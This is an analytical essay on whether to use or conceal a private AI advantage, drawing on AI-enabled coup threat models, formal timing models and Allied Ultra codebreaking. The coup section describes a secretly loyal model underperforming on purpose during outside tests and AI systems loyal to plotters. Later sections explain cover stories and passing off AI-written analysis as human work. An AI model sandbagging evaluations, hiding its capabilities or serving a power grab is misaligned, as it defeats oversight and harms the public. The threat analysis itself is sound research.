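# Using a private AI advantage widely or keeping it hidden

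## What a private AI advantage is and how using it gives it away

A private capability is something one actor can do with artificial intelligence (AI) that rivals, regulators and the public cannot do and may not know about. The actor might be a company with a stronger model than anyone else's, an intelligence agency, or a single employee with access that colleagues lack. The holder gains from the capability only by using it, and each use gives other people a chance to notice, a problem much older than AI. Exposure is the process by which others learn that a capability exists, who has it or how it works. It tends to grow with the scale of use, meaning how often the holder uses the capability and on how many targets or for how many customers.

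Private AI capabilities usually begin with internal deployment, the use of an AI model only within the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies developing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines an internally deployed system as one that already performs tasks and generates value, but only for its maker. The system is often a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. A company may release the model later or, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out, keep it internal for its entire lifetime.

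A private AI capability has no effect on the outside world until someone uses it. A model's share price forecasts don't move the market until somebody trades on them, and its propaganda doesn't sway anyone until it reaches readers. In *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar makes the same point about political power. She argues that people who hold power today will fight to keep it, and that very good AI "doesn't automatically put you in charge of key institutions". Its owner would still have to seize those institutions, grow rich enough to bypass them, or damage the public's ability to understand events and coordinate. Any of these would affect other people, who may notice.

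Secret weapons make poor threats, even though a threat can work without anyone carrying it out. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) explains why. A government can't deter an adversary with a capability it conceals. If it announces the capability without proof, the adversary will probably not believe the claim, and if it demonstrates the capability, the adversary can start work on a countermeasure.

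### The exclusive-access argument

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. One danger they describe is exclusive access to systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. Such systems were well beyond anything that existed when they wrote. If everybody had them, different groups could keep one another in check, so the danger comes from unequal access. They expect access to narrow to fewer companies, and to fewer people within each company.

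The rising cost of training will leave fewer companies competing, governments may merge projects for security reasons, and the first developer to automate AI research could get far ahead of the rest. Within the leading company, security rules could keep most employees away from the most dangerous capabilities while executives demand unrestricted access. AI systems could also replace the human researchers who now need access to do their jobs. The few people who still had access might then be able to hide how good their systems are. In April 2025, companies did not have to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. A model secretly loyal to its owners could also underperform on purpose when outsiders tested it.

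Nearly all of that can happen indoors. The later steps are harder to hide:

- To hack a military's autonomous weapons, plotters can look for vulnerabilities in private, but the attack has to disable or capture many systems at once. It also presupposes that the military has openly deployed such weapons on a large scale.
- To build a force of their own, plotters need factories and robots. In Forethought's illustrative scenario, a company first raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge industrial base, and the government tries to break it up before any armed drones appear.
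- A head of state can take strategic advice from an AI in secret. Winning elections, prosecuting opponents and dissolving a legislature are public acts, even if nobody knows how much of the planning a machine did.

The seizure of power is itself deliberately public. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds by convincing the armed forces that it has already succeeded, so plotters capture radio stations.

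Forethought replies that raising an army is visible today because it is slow and involves many people, so others would notice and stop it. If AI did the design and manufacturing, the build-up could be quick, with nobody there to blow the whistle. This argument is more convincing about whistleblowers than about physical signs, because a factory occupies land and draws power whoever staffs it. Still, a coup has to work only once, so plotters lose little if they are exposed after they have won, whereas a trading firm or a seller of hacking tools must protect its secret through repeated use.

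Davidson is less sure about exclusive access than about the other dangers in the report. Asked on AXRP whether a head of state could stage a coup with exclusive access alone, he called it "a lot less clear", since it would require something like a small group of automated factories making weapons far better than anyone else's. He thinks the more obvious use of a private AI adviser is to work out how to get AI systems loyal to the person it advises installed throughout the government and the military. A president has to intervene heavily in AI development to get exclusive access, but can then push for loyal systems "in plain sight", claiming the authority of a commander-in-chief. A company has exclusive access by default but would have to hide the loyalty it builds in, and someone who kept a copy of the model might discover that loyalty five years later with a new test.

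No coup of this kind has happened, so the argument rests on invented scenarios and forecasts about AI progress. Hadshar grants that a runaway lead might never appear, or might fade and let those behind catch up. The argument has a narrower use in thinking about secrecy, because it separates the part of a private advantage that a few people can build up unseen from the part that has to involve the outside world.

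### What others can learn

Outsiders can learn that a capability exists, who holds it, or how it works, and they often learn one of these without the others.

Rivals can benefit just from learning that a capability exists. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) observes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to try to replicate it. Secrecy can have a similar effect if an adversary notices it and infers that the hidden idea is worth having. There is some evidence that publicity has had this effect in AI. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier (2022) studied nine models resembling GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI announced in 2020, and concluded that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up their development. But Cottier also credits the release of open-source tools,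 and found that access to computing power remained a significant barrier.

A developer can let the public use a capability without revealing who holds it. On March 11, 2026, a powerful free model called Hunter Alpha appeared anonymously on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many AI models. According to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*, which carried a Reuters report, users ran more than a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) through it before the phone and car maker Xiaomi said a week later that the model was its own.

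The United States hid how its stealth aircraft worked, though by the 1980s the Soviet Union knew they could evade radar. Green and Long describe a campaign that apparently fed Soviet intelligence misleading technical details, enough to show that stealth was real but not enough to defeat it. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Part of this account comes from one of the campaign's architects, and the Soviets might have failed to counter stealth even if they had not been misled.

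Which of the three matters most depends on the capability. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, or an attack that uses one. Its value depends almost entirely on keeping the method secret, because a maker who learns of the flaw can fix it without finding out who was exploiting it. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. Its techniques may already be common knowledge, but it loses its effect when people learn who is running it.

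### How they learn it

Using a capability exposes it most directly through its effects. In late December 2016 an anonymous account began beating the world's best players of the board game Go online. It won more than 50 games, with one possible tie after an opponent's connection failed. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* reports that players already suspected they were facing a program, but they could not be certain whose, since Chinese and South Korean scientists were working on one too. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017) records that on January 4, 2017, Google's AI company DeepMind confirmed that the player was a new version of its AlphaGo. Nobody had leaked the secret, but the results were too good for a human, and the published games also let other players study the program's moves.

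Using an advantage also leaves traces, such as logs, fragments of code or habits of phrasing, but these can mislead. Hunter Alpha's replies to Reuters, reported in The Standard, gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date given by the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Because of that match and the model's size and timing, observers suspected DeepSeek, but the model came from a Xiaomi team run by a former DeepSeek researcher.

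People who know about a capability can reveal it even if no one uses it. During the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret until a spy ring told the Soviets. The usual defence is to tell fewer people, but that makes the capability harder to use. Green and Long note that even in classified war games many players lack clearance for the most secret programmes, so planners have to trust that a capability exists and will work, without learning how to use it. AI could reduce this problem, because a company that replaces researchers with AI systems has fewer people who can leak its secrets.

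The resources a capability consumes are harder to shrink. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a November 2026 profile of a data centre in Inner Mongolia, works out when individual buildings began operating partly from satellite images in which the cooling tower fans appear to be turning. Epoch estimates that the site has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 processors, based on the cooling equipment, company disclosures and information about chips. This kind of evidence reveals little beyond capacity. Epoch's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says that large data centres are hard to hide but that outsiders often do not know who is using the computers inside.

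Effects and traces come from use, so a holder can limit them by waiting. But an advantage can be lost even while unused, because employees can leave, satellites keep passing overhead, and a rival may make the same discovery independently. Models of the timing problem therefore separate a capability's stealth, which is its chance of surviving a period of use, from its persistence, which is its chance of surviving a period of disuse.

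### Who reacts

Exposure harms the holder of an advantage only when somebody acts on it, as when a target defends itself. The United States feared that the Soviets would counter its submarine tracking, for example by making their boats quieter. After the spy ring's disclosures, the Soviets did find ways to make the tracking less effective, and the United States needed years to recover even part of what it had lost.

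Bostrom writes that competitors ordinarily copy a rival by watching how it works, taking its products apart and hiring its staff. AI developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, so every answer sold to a customer is potential training material for a competitor. Bostrom suggests, without data, that secrets may leak faster as the gap widens, and that it may not be feasible to keep more than about one generation of weapons hidden from an enemy. If this holds for AI, a very large lead would be harder to keep private than a small one.

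Regulators can intervene if they know about a private AI system, but they will struggle to enforce any rule on one they have never heard of. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the European Union's AI Act probably covers a system that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for systems built and used solely for scientific research.

These reactions vary in speed and cost, which affects how much secrecy is worth. Green and Long advise governments to ask whether a capability is unique and how easily the adversary could counter it. They contrast two American programmes of the 1980s. One, allegedly called CANOPY WING, would have interfered with Soviet command systems by exploiting weaknesses that the Soviets could have fixed fairly easily, so the United States did not signal it. The other intercepted the radio traffic of Soviet air defences.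 After the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Washington released the intercepts to show that Moscow was lying about it. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing the Soviet communications system would have been expensive and bureaucratically difficult. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, similarly concludes that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt the adversary's ability to respond.

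A holder who wants the gains without the reaction can try deception. A cover story is a false but plausible explanation of how an actor knew or did something, such as crediting a lucky patrol for a discovery that came from a decoded message. Laundering an output means presenting it so that others cannot infer the capability that produced it. A company does this when it publishes AI-written analysis under the names of human analysts, even if no one asks for an explanation. Both methods protect against people who study the effects, but they do little against a defector or a satellite photograph.

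Secrets that never came out can't be studied, so the known historical cases are mostly ones in which secrecy eventually failed or the holder chose to end it. These cases give a skewed picture of how well secrecy works, but they can still show what the holder gained, what gave the capability away, how long the secrecy lasted and what the holder lost afterwards.

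## A model of when to use an advantage that use may destroy

The holder of a secret capability has to decide whether using it now is worth the risk of losing it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a formula for this decision. The paper adapts a model Axelrod published in 1979 about when to spring a surprise and applies it to tools for breaking into a rival's computers, but the mathematics isn't specific to hacking.

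### The formula

The model divides time into periods, say years. The stakes in a given year, s, are how much the holder would gain by using the capability that year. The holder knows this year's stakes and how likely various stakes are in future years, but not when high stakes will come. The best policy is to set a threshold, T, and use the capability whenever the stakes reach it. G(T) is the average gain per use. Raising T increases this average but makes use rarer.

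Stealth, S, is the chance that the capability still works next year if the holder uses it now, and persistence, P, is that chance if the holder doesn't. The discount rate, w, converts next year's gains into today's terms, so at w = 0.9 a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.

Call the value of holding the capability V. If the stakes reach the threshold, the holder collects G(T) and has a chance S of still owning something worth V a year later, which adds wSV. If the stakes fall short, the holder collects nothing and keeps wPV. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives:

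V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

V appears on both sides because the holder will face the same choice next year. Solving for it gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

The numerator is the gain the holder can expect per year while the capability lasts. The denominator is the rate at which the capability's value falls. Its 1 − wP term covers discounting and the risk of losing the capability without using it, and its other term adds the extra risk from use. The best threshold maximizes V.

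On any single occasion, using the capability gains s now but lowers its future value from wPV to wSV, so the holder should use it when s is greater than w(P − S)V.

### A worked example

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the formula with an example in which the roll of a fair six-sided die sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence.

| Threshold T | Chance of use each year | Average gain G(T) | V if P = 0.8, S = 0.4 | V if P = 0.3, S = 0.15 |
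|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/6 | 3.5 | 5.47 | **4.05** |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4.0 | 5.75 | 3.96 |
| 3 | 4/6 | 4.5 | **5.77** | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3/6 | 5.0 | 5.43 | 3.13 |
| 5 | 2/6 | 5.5 | 4.58 | 2.37 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 2.94 | 1.33 |

With a threshold of 3 and P = 0.8, four of the six faces qualify and their average is 4.5, so the numerator is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3. The denominator is (1 − 0.72) + 4/6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.52, which makes V about 5.77. No other threshold does better, though 2 comes very close. Each use reduces future value by 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08, so a roll of 2 is only just too low to act on. Here, too much patience loses more value than too little. A holder who always acts loses about 5% of the best possible value, while one who waits for a 6 loses almost half.

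With P = 0.3, each use reduces the holder's expected future gains by only about 0.55, less than the smallest possible gain from using the capability now. The capability will probably be gone next year whatever the holder does, so the holder does best to use it at once.

Low stealth favours waiting because each use is more likely to destroy the capability. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold is 3 when stealth is 0.4 but 1 when stealth is 0.7. High persistence also favours waiting because an idle capability keeps its value. If the capability is certain to survive disuse and has an even chance of surviving use, the best threshold is 4.

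The holder should also be more patient when very large stakes come up occasionally. Axelrod and Iliev suggest replacing the six payoffs with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They don't work through this example, but with P = 0.8 and S = 0.4 their formula gives a best threshold of 8, so the holder acts on half of all rolls instead of two thirds. If the stakes never change, the holder gains nothing by waiting. For example, a criminal selling stolen card numbers should use a break-in method as soon and for as long as possible.

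### How long unused secrets last

Zero-days provide unusually good evidence on how long an advantage lasts, because whoever finds a flaw can check later whether it has become public. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) examined more than 200 flaws supplied by a group of vulnerability researchers. Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017). A quarter of the flaws did not survive 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5.

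Herr, Ablon and colleagues give a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, but warn that the rate changes with the time interval chosen. If the risk is the same every year, these figures put persistence between 0.87 and 0.94. In the die game, the best threshold is 3 throughout that range, as long as stealth is half of persistence.

The estimates have weaknesses. *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, from Motherboard, reports that the data cover 2002 to 2016 and that over half of the flaws were still unknown to the public, so their full lifetimes had to be estimated. All the flaws came from one source. The data also predate AI systems that search for flaws, and Axelrod and Iliev's model implies that more searching lowers persistence, which makes holders act sooner and reduces a flaw's value.

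Persistence also depends on the target. Another RAND report found that mobile phones get minor software updates every 20 days on average, while industrial control systems get them every 178 days. It estimated that maintaining at least five working cyber weapons for five years would cost anywhere from $125 million to $375 million, partly because nobody knows how long the underlying flaws will last.

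There is less evidence on stealth. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for zero-day attacks, which would mean stealth of roughly 0.3 a year if the risk of discovery were constant. That average excludes attacks that were never discovered, so true stealth may be higher.

### Limits of the model and a rival to it

Axelrod and Iliev assume that this year's stakes don't help predict next year's, although a crisis this month makes a crisis next month more likely. Their model also has only one player, so the target never learns or retaliates. They think the gains are the hardest part to estimate, because exposure can put other targets on guard or weaken a norm against such attacks.

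Stealth can be hard to judge even after a resource has been used. In September 2010, during a dispute over a detained fishing captain, China stopped exporting rare earths, materials that electronics makers need. China controlled 97% of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China had wasted a resource with high persistence and very low stealth, and could not coerce anyone the same way again. But when China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, foreign carmakers ran short of magnets, so the resource had survived its first use better than Axelrod and Iliev thought.

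Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that "stakes" are too vague to measure, since politicians tend to treat every situation as high-stakes. They add that the model leaves out losses after discovery, such as the damage to relations with Germany after reports that the United States had tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. In their own model, the holder picks a date to deploy a weapon. The weapon's value is the gain on that date, discounted and multiplied by the chance that the weapon has survived until then, plus later gains while it stays hidden, minus later losses once it is found.

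Paulson and Griffin prove that when gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the holder should deploy the weapon immediately or never. Delay reduces a net gain and can't turn a net loss into a gain. For example, with a gain of 5 a year, stealth of 0.5 and a loss of 1 for every year after discovery, their formula shows that the holder should use the weapon immediately. If the loss is 2 instead, the holder should never use it.

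Paulson and Griffin also simulated gains that drift up and down at random. The best date was usually the last one available when the swings were small, and usually near the start when the swings were ten times larger. This is weak evidence for acting early, because Paulson and Griffin picked the best date on each simulated path after seeing the whole path, which no real holder can do. The result seems to contradict Axelrod and Iliev, for whom the prospect of unusually large stakes is a reason to wait.

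Each pair applied its model to the same four episodes, including the Stuxnet worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and chose the inputs knowing what had happened, so neither exercise tests whether the model can predict outcomes. The die-game thresholds are therefore best read as showing the direction of each factor's effect, since real stakes have no set numerical values.

### Adding the scale of use

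In both models, stealth covers a whole period, whether the holder uses the capability once or a thousand times. Neither paper includes the following extension. Suppose that observers notice each use with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that the secret survives n uses is then (1 − q)^n. If q is 1%, that probability is 37% after 100 uses and under 1% after 500. If q is 0.1%, the figures are 90% and 61%.

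In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, n uses a year give a stealth of P(1 − q)^n, so holders partly determine their stealth when they decide how widely to use a capability. Each extra use loses, on average, about q times the value of keeping the secret. If the secret is worth 1,000 and q is 1%, a use that gains less than 10 isn't worthwhile, even though it has a 99% chance of going unnoticed.

Real detections are not independent. One win can pass for luck, but Go players came to suspect that their anonymous opponent was a program as its wins accumulated. A defender who catches one use also learns what to look for, and may find earlier uses in old logs. These effects make heavy use more dangerous than the formula implies.

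Uncertainty about q has the opposite effect. Suppose there is an even chance that a method is undetectable and an even chance that observers notice it 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but the secret now has a 57% chance of surviving 100 uses and a 50% chance of surviving 500. A long run without detection is some evidence that the method is safe, though somebody may have noticed without the holder finding out.

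The chance of detection also changes over time. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between technologies that help states build nuclear weapons in secret and technologies that detect them. They assume that commercial AI drives smooth improvement in the first group, while detection improves in jumps. They too treat events as independent, and call this a simplification.

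If AI progress is slow, Allison and Herzog calculate an expected 0.17 undetected attempts to build a weapon over ten years, and a large early investment in detection cuts that almost to zero. If the enabling technologies double every seven months, the expected number rises to 0.40 and the same investment barely changes it. They chose their inputs for plausibility and do not offer the results as forecasts. Still, a holder who assumes that observers will not improve could badly misjudge how long a secret will last.

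### Revealing a capability without using it

A state can also influence a rival by revealing a capability, an option that both timing models leave out. In International Security's 2021 podcast interview *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Long explains that his and Green's two tests, uniqueness and ease of countering, can conflict. The choice is easy when both favour secrecy or both favour revealing. It is harder when a capability is unique but hard to counter, or replaceable but easy to counter, and then depends on estimates such as how long a fix would take.

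The answer changed over time for American submarine tracking. In the 1960s the tracking gave the United States warning of Soviet war plans that few other sources could provide, and Washington thought the Soviets could fairly easily make their submarines harder to track, so both tests favoured secrecy. After John Walker's spy ring exposed the tracking, the Soviets built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the United States believed the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines whatever they knew. Navy chiefs began discussing the tracking in testimony to Congress to persuade Moscow that competing would be too expensive. Green and Long say this history confirms their predictions, but it covers only one rivalry.

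Long thinks revealing an advantage is most useful in peacetime, because in a major war a state will use what it has, and in a crisis an adversary can back down, repair the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, sees more room for revealing an advantage during crises, where doing so can substitute for military action, make brinkmanship less risky or compensate for weakness on the battlefield.

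A state can sometimes show what a capability does while hiding how it works, as the United States did with stealth aircraft. Green and Long say that such deception may avoid the trade-off "at least temporarily". Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, thinks the deception doesn't have to involve false information. A navy could show that it can hit ships from a certain distance while withholding the technical details of the missile and its sensors. Holmes adds that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because its operators never practise with it in realistic conditions. Axelrod and Iliev's definition of persistence leaves out this risk, since an unused capability can escape discovery and still fail when its owner needs it.

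Green and Long's critics raised a different risk, that the technology will spread. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate this risk in *Correspondence*, an exchange that includes Green and Long's reply. A rival that can't counter a capability may still be able to copy it, and so may other countries that were never the intended audience. The danger is smaller for submarine tracking, which takes a large navy and years of practice, than for an AI technique that a competitor could reproduce once it knew the technique worked. How easily others could copy such a technique matters as much as how easily they could defend against it.

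## Allied codebreaking in the Atlantic

During the Second World War, Germany could have defended itself against Allied codebreaking by changing its ciphers. A new cipher stopped the Allies from reading German submarine messages for ten months in 1942, but Germany never realised how effective the change had been. The Allies then broke the cipher and read submarine messages until the end of the war, while trying to use the information in ways that wouldn't prompt Germany to change ciphers again.

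### What Enigma messages gave away

German submarines, or U-boats, hunted the merchant ships that supplied Britain. They radioed their positions to headquarters, scrambling each message letter by letter with a machine called Enigma, whose settings changed daily. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, guessed short pieces of a message, such as the opening of a routine weather report, and used electromechanical machines to eliminate settings that didn't fit the guess. The resulting intelligence was code-named Ultra.

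Oehlen (2025) reports in *Enigma* that roughly a third of the decrypted U-boat messages gave a position, typically to within a square 11 kilometres across. Radio direction finding, which locates a transmitter by comparing bearings from several stations, usually narrowed the search only to about 10,000 square miles. With positions as precise as those in the messages, the Allies could steer convoys around U-boats or send aircraft and warships to attack them.

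The Allies began reading U-boat messages in mid-1941, after capturing a submarine with its Enigma machine and instructions. Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, says that U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month that spring but averaged 120,000 a month in the second half of the year. He cites an estimate that Ultra saved about 350 ships in that period. Germany had also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean, though Hinsley credits Ultra with forcing that move too.

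According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a website on the history of encryption, the U-boat commander, Admiral Karl Dönitz, became suspicious because his U-boats' results were falling. German intelligence assured him that Enigma was unbreakable, but he insisted on better security. The Atlantic U-boats switched to a new cipher in February 1942, and the Allies couldn't read it until December. Sinkings of merchant ships rose two- to threefold. Some of that increase came from U-boats finding easy targets along the coast of the United States, which had just entered the war.

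Even after December the Allies often read messages too late. Patrick Beesly, former deputy chief of the British Admiralty's submarine plotting room, recalled in *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) that in early 1943 the delay ranged from nothing to ten days. Intelligence more than 48 hours old was usually useful only as background.

### Five ways to disguise the source

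USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a formerly top-secret report by the United States Communications Intelligence Board, lists five main ways in which the Allies protected communications intelligence (COMINT):

- Commanders sent aircraft or ground patrols to look at a target before they attacked it.
- Intelligence officers passed on decrypted information as if it had come from prisoners, deserters, sightings or secret agents, and sometimes manufactured the agents' reports.
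- They attributed information from difficult ciphers to lower-grade radio intelligence.
- They put conclusions from decrypts into general intelligence summaries, with no hint of where the conclusions came from.
- They turned decrypts into operational orders that left out exact times, places and target names, so that an enemy who captured an order couldn't trace it back.

The reconnaissance flight gave the enemy a false explanation for what the Allies knew. The other methods mainly hid the source of information from Allied soldiers and sailors, whom the enemy might capture or overhear. For example, the US Ninth Air Force knew from low-grade radio intelligence that whenever German jets flew, ordinary fighters were also flying some unknown mission. Ultra revealed that the fighters were guarding the jets' airfields during take-off and landing. Staff officers could then publish this as a guess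 based on the radio evidence.

Under joint British and American rules of March 1944, a momentary tactical advantage did not justify any risk to the source. The rules restricted Ultra to named officers, normally at army headquarters or above, and advised against transferring those officers to posts where the enemy might capture them.

American commanders hunting U-boats at sea received position estimates that supposedly came from direction finding. USCIB claims that the Germans never suspected the truth and concluded that the Allies had new or greatly improved long-range detection devices. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Rebecca Ratcliff's book *Delusions of Intelligence*, supports the point about detection devices, saying that the Germans blamed radar and similar equipment as U-boat losses rose. Britain encouraged this belief by spreading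 a rumour about a new radar that could detect U-boats at great distances. But USCIB is wrong that the Germans never suspected codebreaking, since they investigated the possibility several times.

### Measuring what the decrypts achieved

Oehlen collected 43,272 decrypted U-boat messages from December 1942 to May 1945 and used software to extract each boat's identity, the time, and whether the message gave a location. He then matched the messages to the records of 676 U-boats. Oehlen checked 100 messages by hand and found that the software had identified 42 of the 47 position reports, with no false positives.

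His main test is an event study. For each day, he compared boats whose positions the Allies learned from that day's messages with other boats on patrol whose positions had not appeared in a decrypt that day or in the previous five. He followed both groups from five days before the message to five days after. If the two groups' outcomes would otherwise have changed similarly, the gap that opens after the message is the effect of the Allies reading it.

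Before the position message, the groups did not differ systematically. Afterwards, the boats whose positions the Allies had read sank 0.72 fewer merchant ships per 100 days on patrol, a fall of about 80% from the average of 0.89. The effect lasted at least five days. The boats' chance of survival fell by only 1.1 percentage points, or one extra U-boat sunk for every 90 position messages.

A U-boat might report its position at an unusual moment, such as when it sighted a convoy, which could distort the comparison. The results stayed similar when Oehlen left out messages that mentioned convoys, and when he adjusted for the revealed boats tending to be farther west. Messages without a location had little effect, which suggests that the decrypted content mattered more than the radio signal.

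Oehlen also compared odd and even dates, because part of Enigma's settings changed only on odd dates, which made traffic on even dates easier to break. Codebreakers found the settings eight hours faster on even dates, compared with an average of 30 hours, and U-boats hit 23% fewer merchant ships. U-boat losses showed no similar pattern. This evidence is weaker than the event study because the gap in ships hit was about as large in absolute terms when the Allies could not read the messages. However, that gap was statistically insignificant and only 6% of a much higher average.

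To estimate the total benefit, Oehlen multiplied 7,443 position reports by six days and by 0.0072 ships a day, which gives about 322 ships saved directly. A simulation added 99 ships that U-boats would have sunk if decrypts had not helped the Allies destroy those U-boats first, for a total of 421. U-boats sank 601 merchant ships in the period, so the decrypts prevented roughly 40% of the losses that would otherwise have occurred, and saved about 6,700 lives.

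The 322 may be too high, because some days would be counted twice if a boat reported its position twice within six days. As a check, Oehlen compared German submarines with Italian and Japanese ones before and after December 1942, and found that sinkings fell by about 32%.

Oehlen attributes most of the ships saved to rerouting, but infers this from the fall in sinkings. Hinsley says that by March 1943 there were too many U-boats for convoys to avoid. He credits the Allied victory that spring to long-range aircraft, better radar and stronger escorts as well as Ultra. Some of the ships Oehlen counts may therefore have survived because escorts were ready for an attack.

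### How noise hides use

Oehlen explains the contrast between ships and U-boats with a signalling model, in which one side's actions can reveal something it wants to hide. Unlike the threshold model of when to use a secret capability, this one includes an opponent who draws conclusions from the results.

Germany does not know whether the Allies can read its messages. In the first of two periods, the Allies choose s, the number of ships they try to save or U-boats they try to sink. Germany sees the result, z = s + ε, where ε is luck, such as weather or mechanical failure, and is equally likely to fall anywhere between −φ/2 and +φ/2. Germany then decides whether to pay for a new cipher, which would remove the Allies' advantage in the second period.

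The Allies' gain in each period is s − s²/(2θ), where θ measures their capacity. It is θ_H if they can read the messages and a lower number, θ_L, if they can't. If secrecy didn't matter, their best choice would be s = θ. In the equilibrium Oehlen describes, Germany changes its cipher only when the result is above θ_L + φ/2, which is the most that Allies without codebreaking could achieve with perfect luck. Allies who can read the messages therefore choose:

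s = θ_H × [1 − β(θ_H − θ_L)/(2φ)]

The term β is the weight they give to the second period. The bracket is less than one, so they hold back, but less so as φ grows.

Suppose θ_H is 10, θ_L is 4 and β is 1. If φ is 10, the Allies aim for 7 and face a 30% chance that Germany changes its cipher. Aiming for 10 would double that chance to 60%. If φ is 30, they aim for 9 and the chance is about 17%. Aiming for 10 would raise it only to 20%.

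Germany knew how many U-boats it had, roughly where they were, and when one failed to return. It knew much less about how many merchant ships were at sea or how many it should expect to sink, and a U-boat crew that met no convoy could not tell whether the Allies had rerouted one. According to the model, the Allies could save ships quite freely but had to be careful about sinking U-boats.

The same principle applied on land. USCIB describes a period when Allied aircraft were attacking villages behind the German front every day. If Ultra revealed that a German division was assembling in a village, planners could add it to the next target list without a cover story, because one more attack would not stand out.

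In the model, Germany judges only by results, but the real Germany also had spies, captured documents and its own codebreakers. The sharp cutoff also depends on luck having a fixed maximum. If extreme luck were rare but possible, no single result would prove that the Allies were reading the messages, though a run of very lucky results could still make Germany suspicious.

### Restraint or hard targets

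The small fall in U-boat survival fits this model. But the Allies may have attacked whenever they could and usually failed, since a U-boat could dive or move away before anyone reached it.

The hunt for U-860 in 1944 shows how long an attack could take. The Allies read an order sending the boat towards India and sent an escort carrier and four destroyers from Brazil to intercept it. On June 9 U-860 reported its exact position. The Allies read the report a day later, but their aircraft did not find and sink the boat until June 15. Oehlen's estimate covers only the five days after a boat reveals its position, so it could miss a hunt this long.

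A U-boat on patrol had an average risk of 0.68% a day, or about 3.4% over five days, so the 1.1-point increase from revealing its position raised that risk by roughly a third. The effect could have been this size even if the Allies attacked at every opportunity.

Oehlen looks for signs of restraint by comparing groups of U-boats. Revealing a position lowered survival by 1.9 points for boats with above-average commanders and hardly at all for the rest. The Allies were probably choosing their targets, because if U-boats were simply hard to sink, the best commanders should have been the hardest to catch. But Oehlen acknowledges that a navy short of ships and aircraft would also go after the most dangerous boats first.

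The effect was larger in 1944 and 1945, when the secret had less time left to be useful. But by then the Allies had better radar and more aircraft, and they were reading messages sooner. Beesly recalled a three-week delay in July 1943 but said delays rarely exceeded 24 hours in 1944.

Oehlen also finds that decrypts endangered U-boats in American waters but had little effect in British ones. He argues that Britain had more to lose if Germany changed its ciphers, and that a shortage of aircraft can't easily explain the difference because British air bases were close. The comparison is crude because the "American" side includes most of the North Atlantic, where British forces fought too. The dividing line there is at 6.31 degrees west, about the longitude of Dublin.

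The documents are better evidence that the Allies showed restraint. An Admiralty directive prohibited operations that might make the enemy suspicious and so endanger the source. In 1944, after a series of successful attacks, the head of the Royal Navy, Andrew Cunningham, advised suspending operations against U-boats. Kenneth Knowles, who ran the US Navy's Atlantic intelligence section, said that the Americans used Ultra more aggressively than the British did.

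None of this shows how many U-boats escaped because the Allies held back. Oehlen knows of no systematic account of the attacks the Allies chose not to make. He estimates that they could have saved about 80 more ships if they had been as effective against U-boats throughout the period as they were in 1944 and 1945, but they were more effective in those years partly because they had better equipment.

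### A dispute about the Mediterranean

In the Mediterranean, the Allies used Ultra to sink ships carrying supplies to Erwin Rommel's army in North Africa. Hinsley says an offensive guided by Ultra destroyed 33% of the cargo and 41% of the fuel sent in the second half of August 1942, forcing Rommel to break off the battle of Alam el Halfa on September 2.

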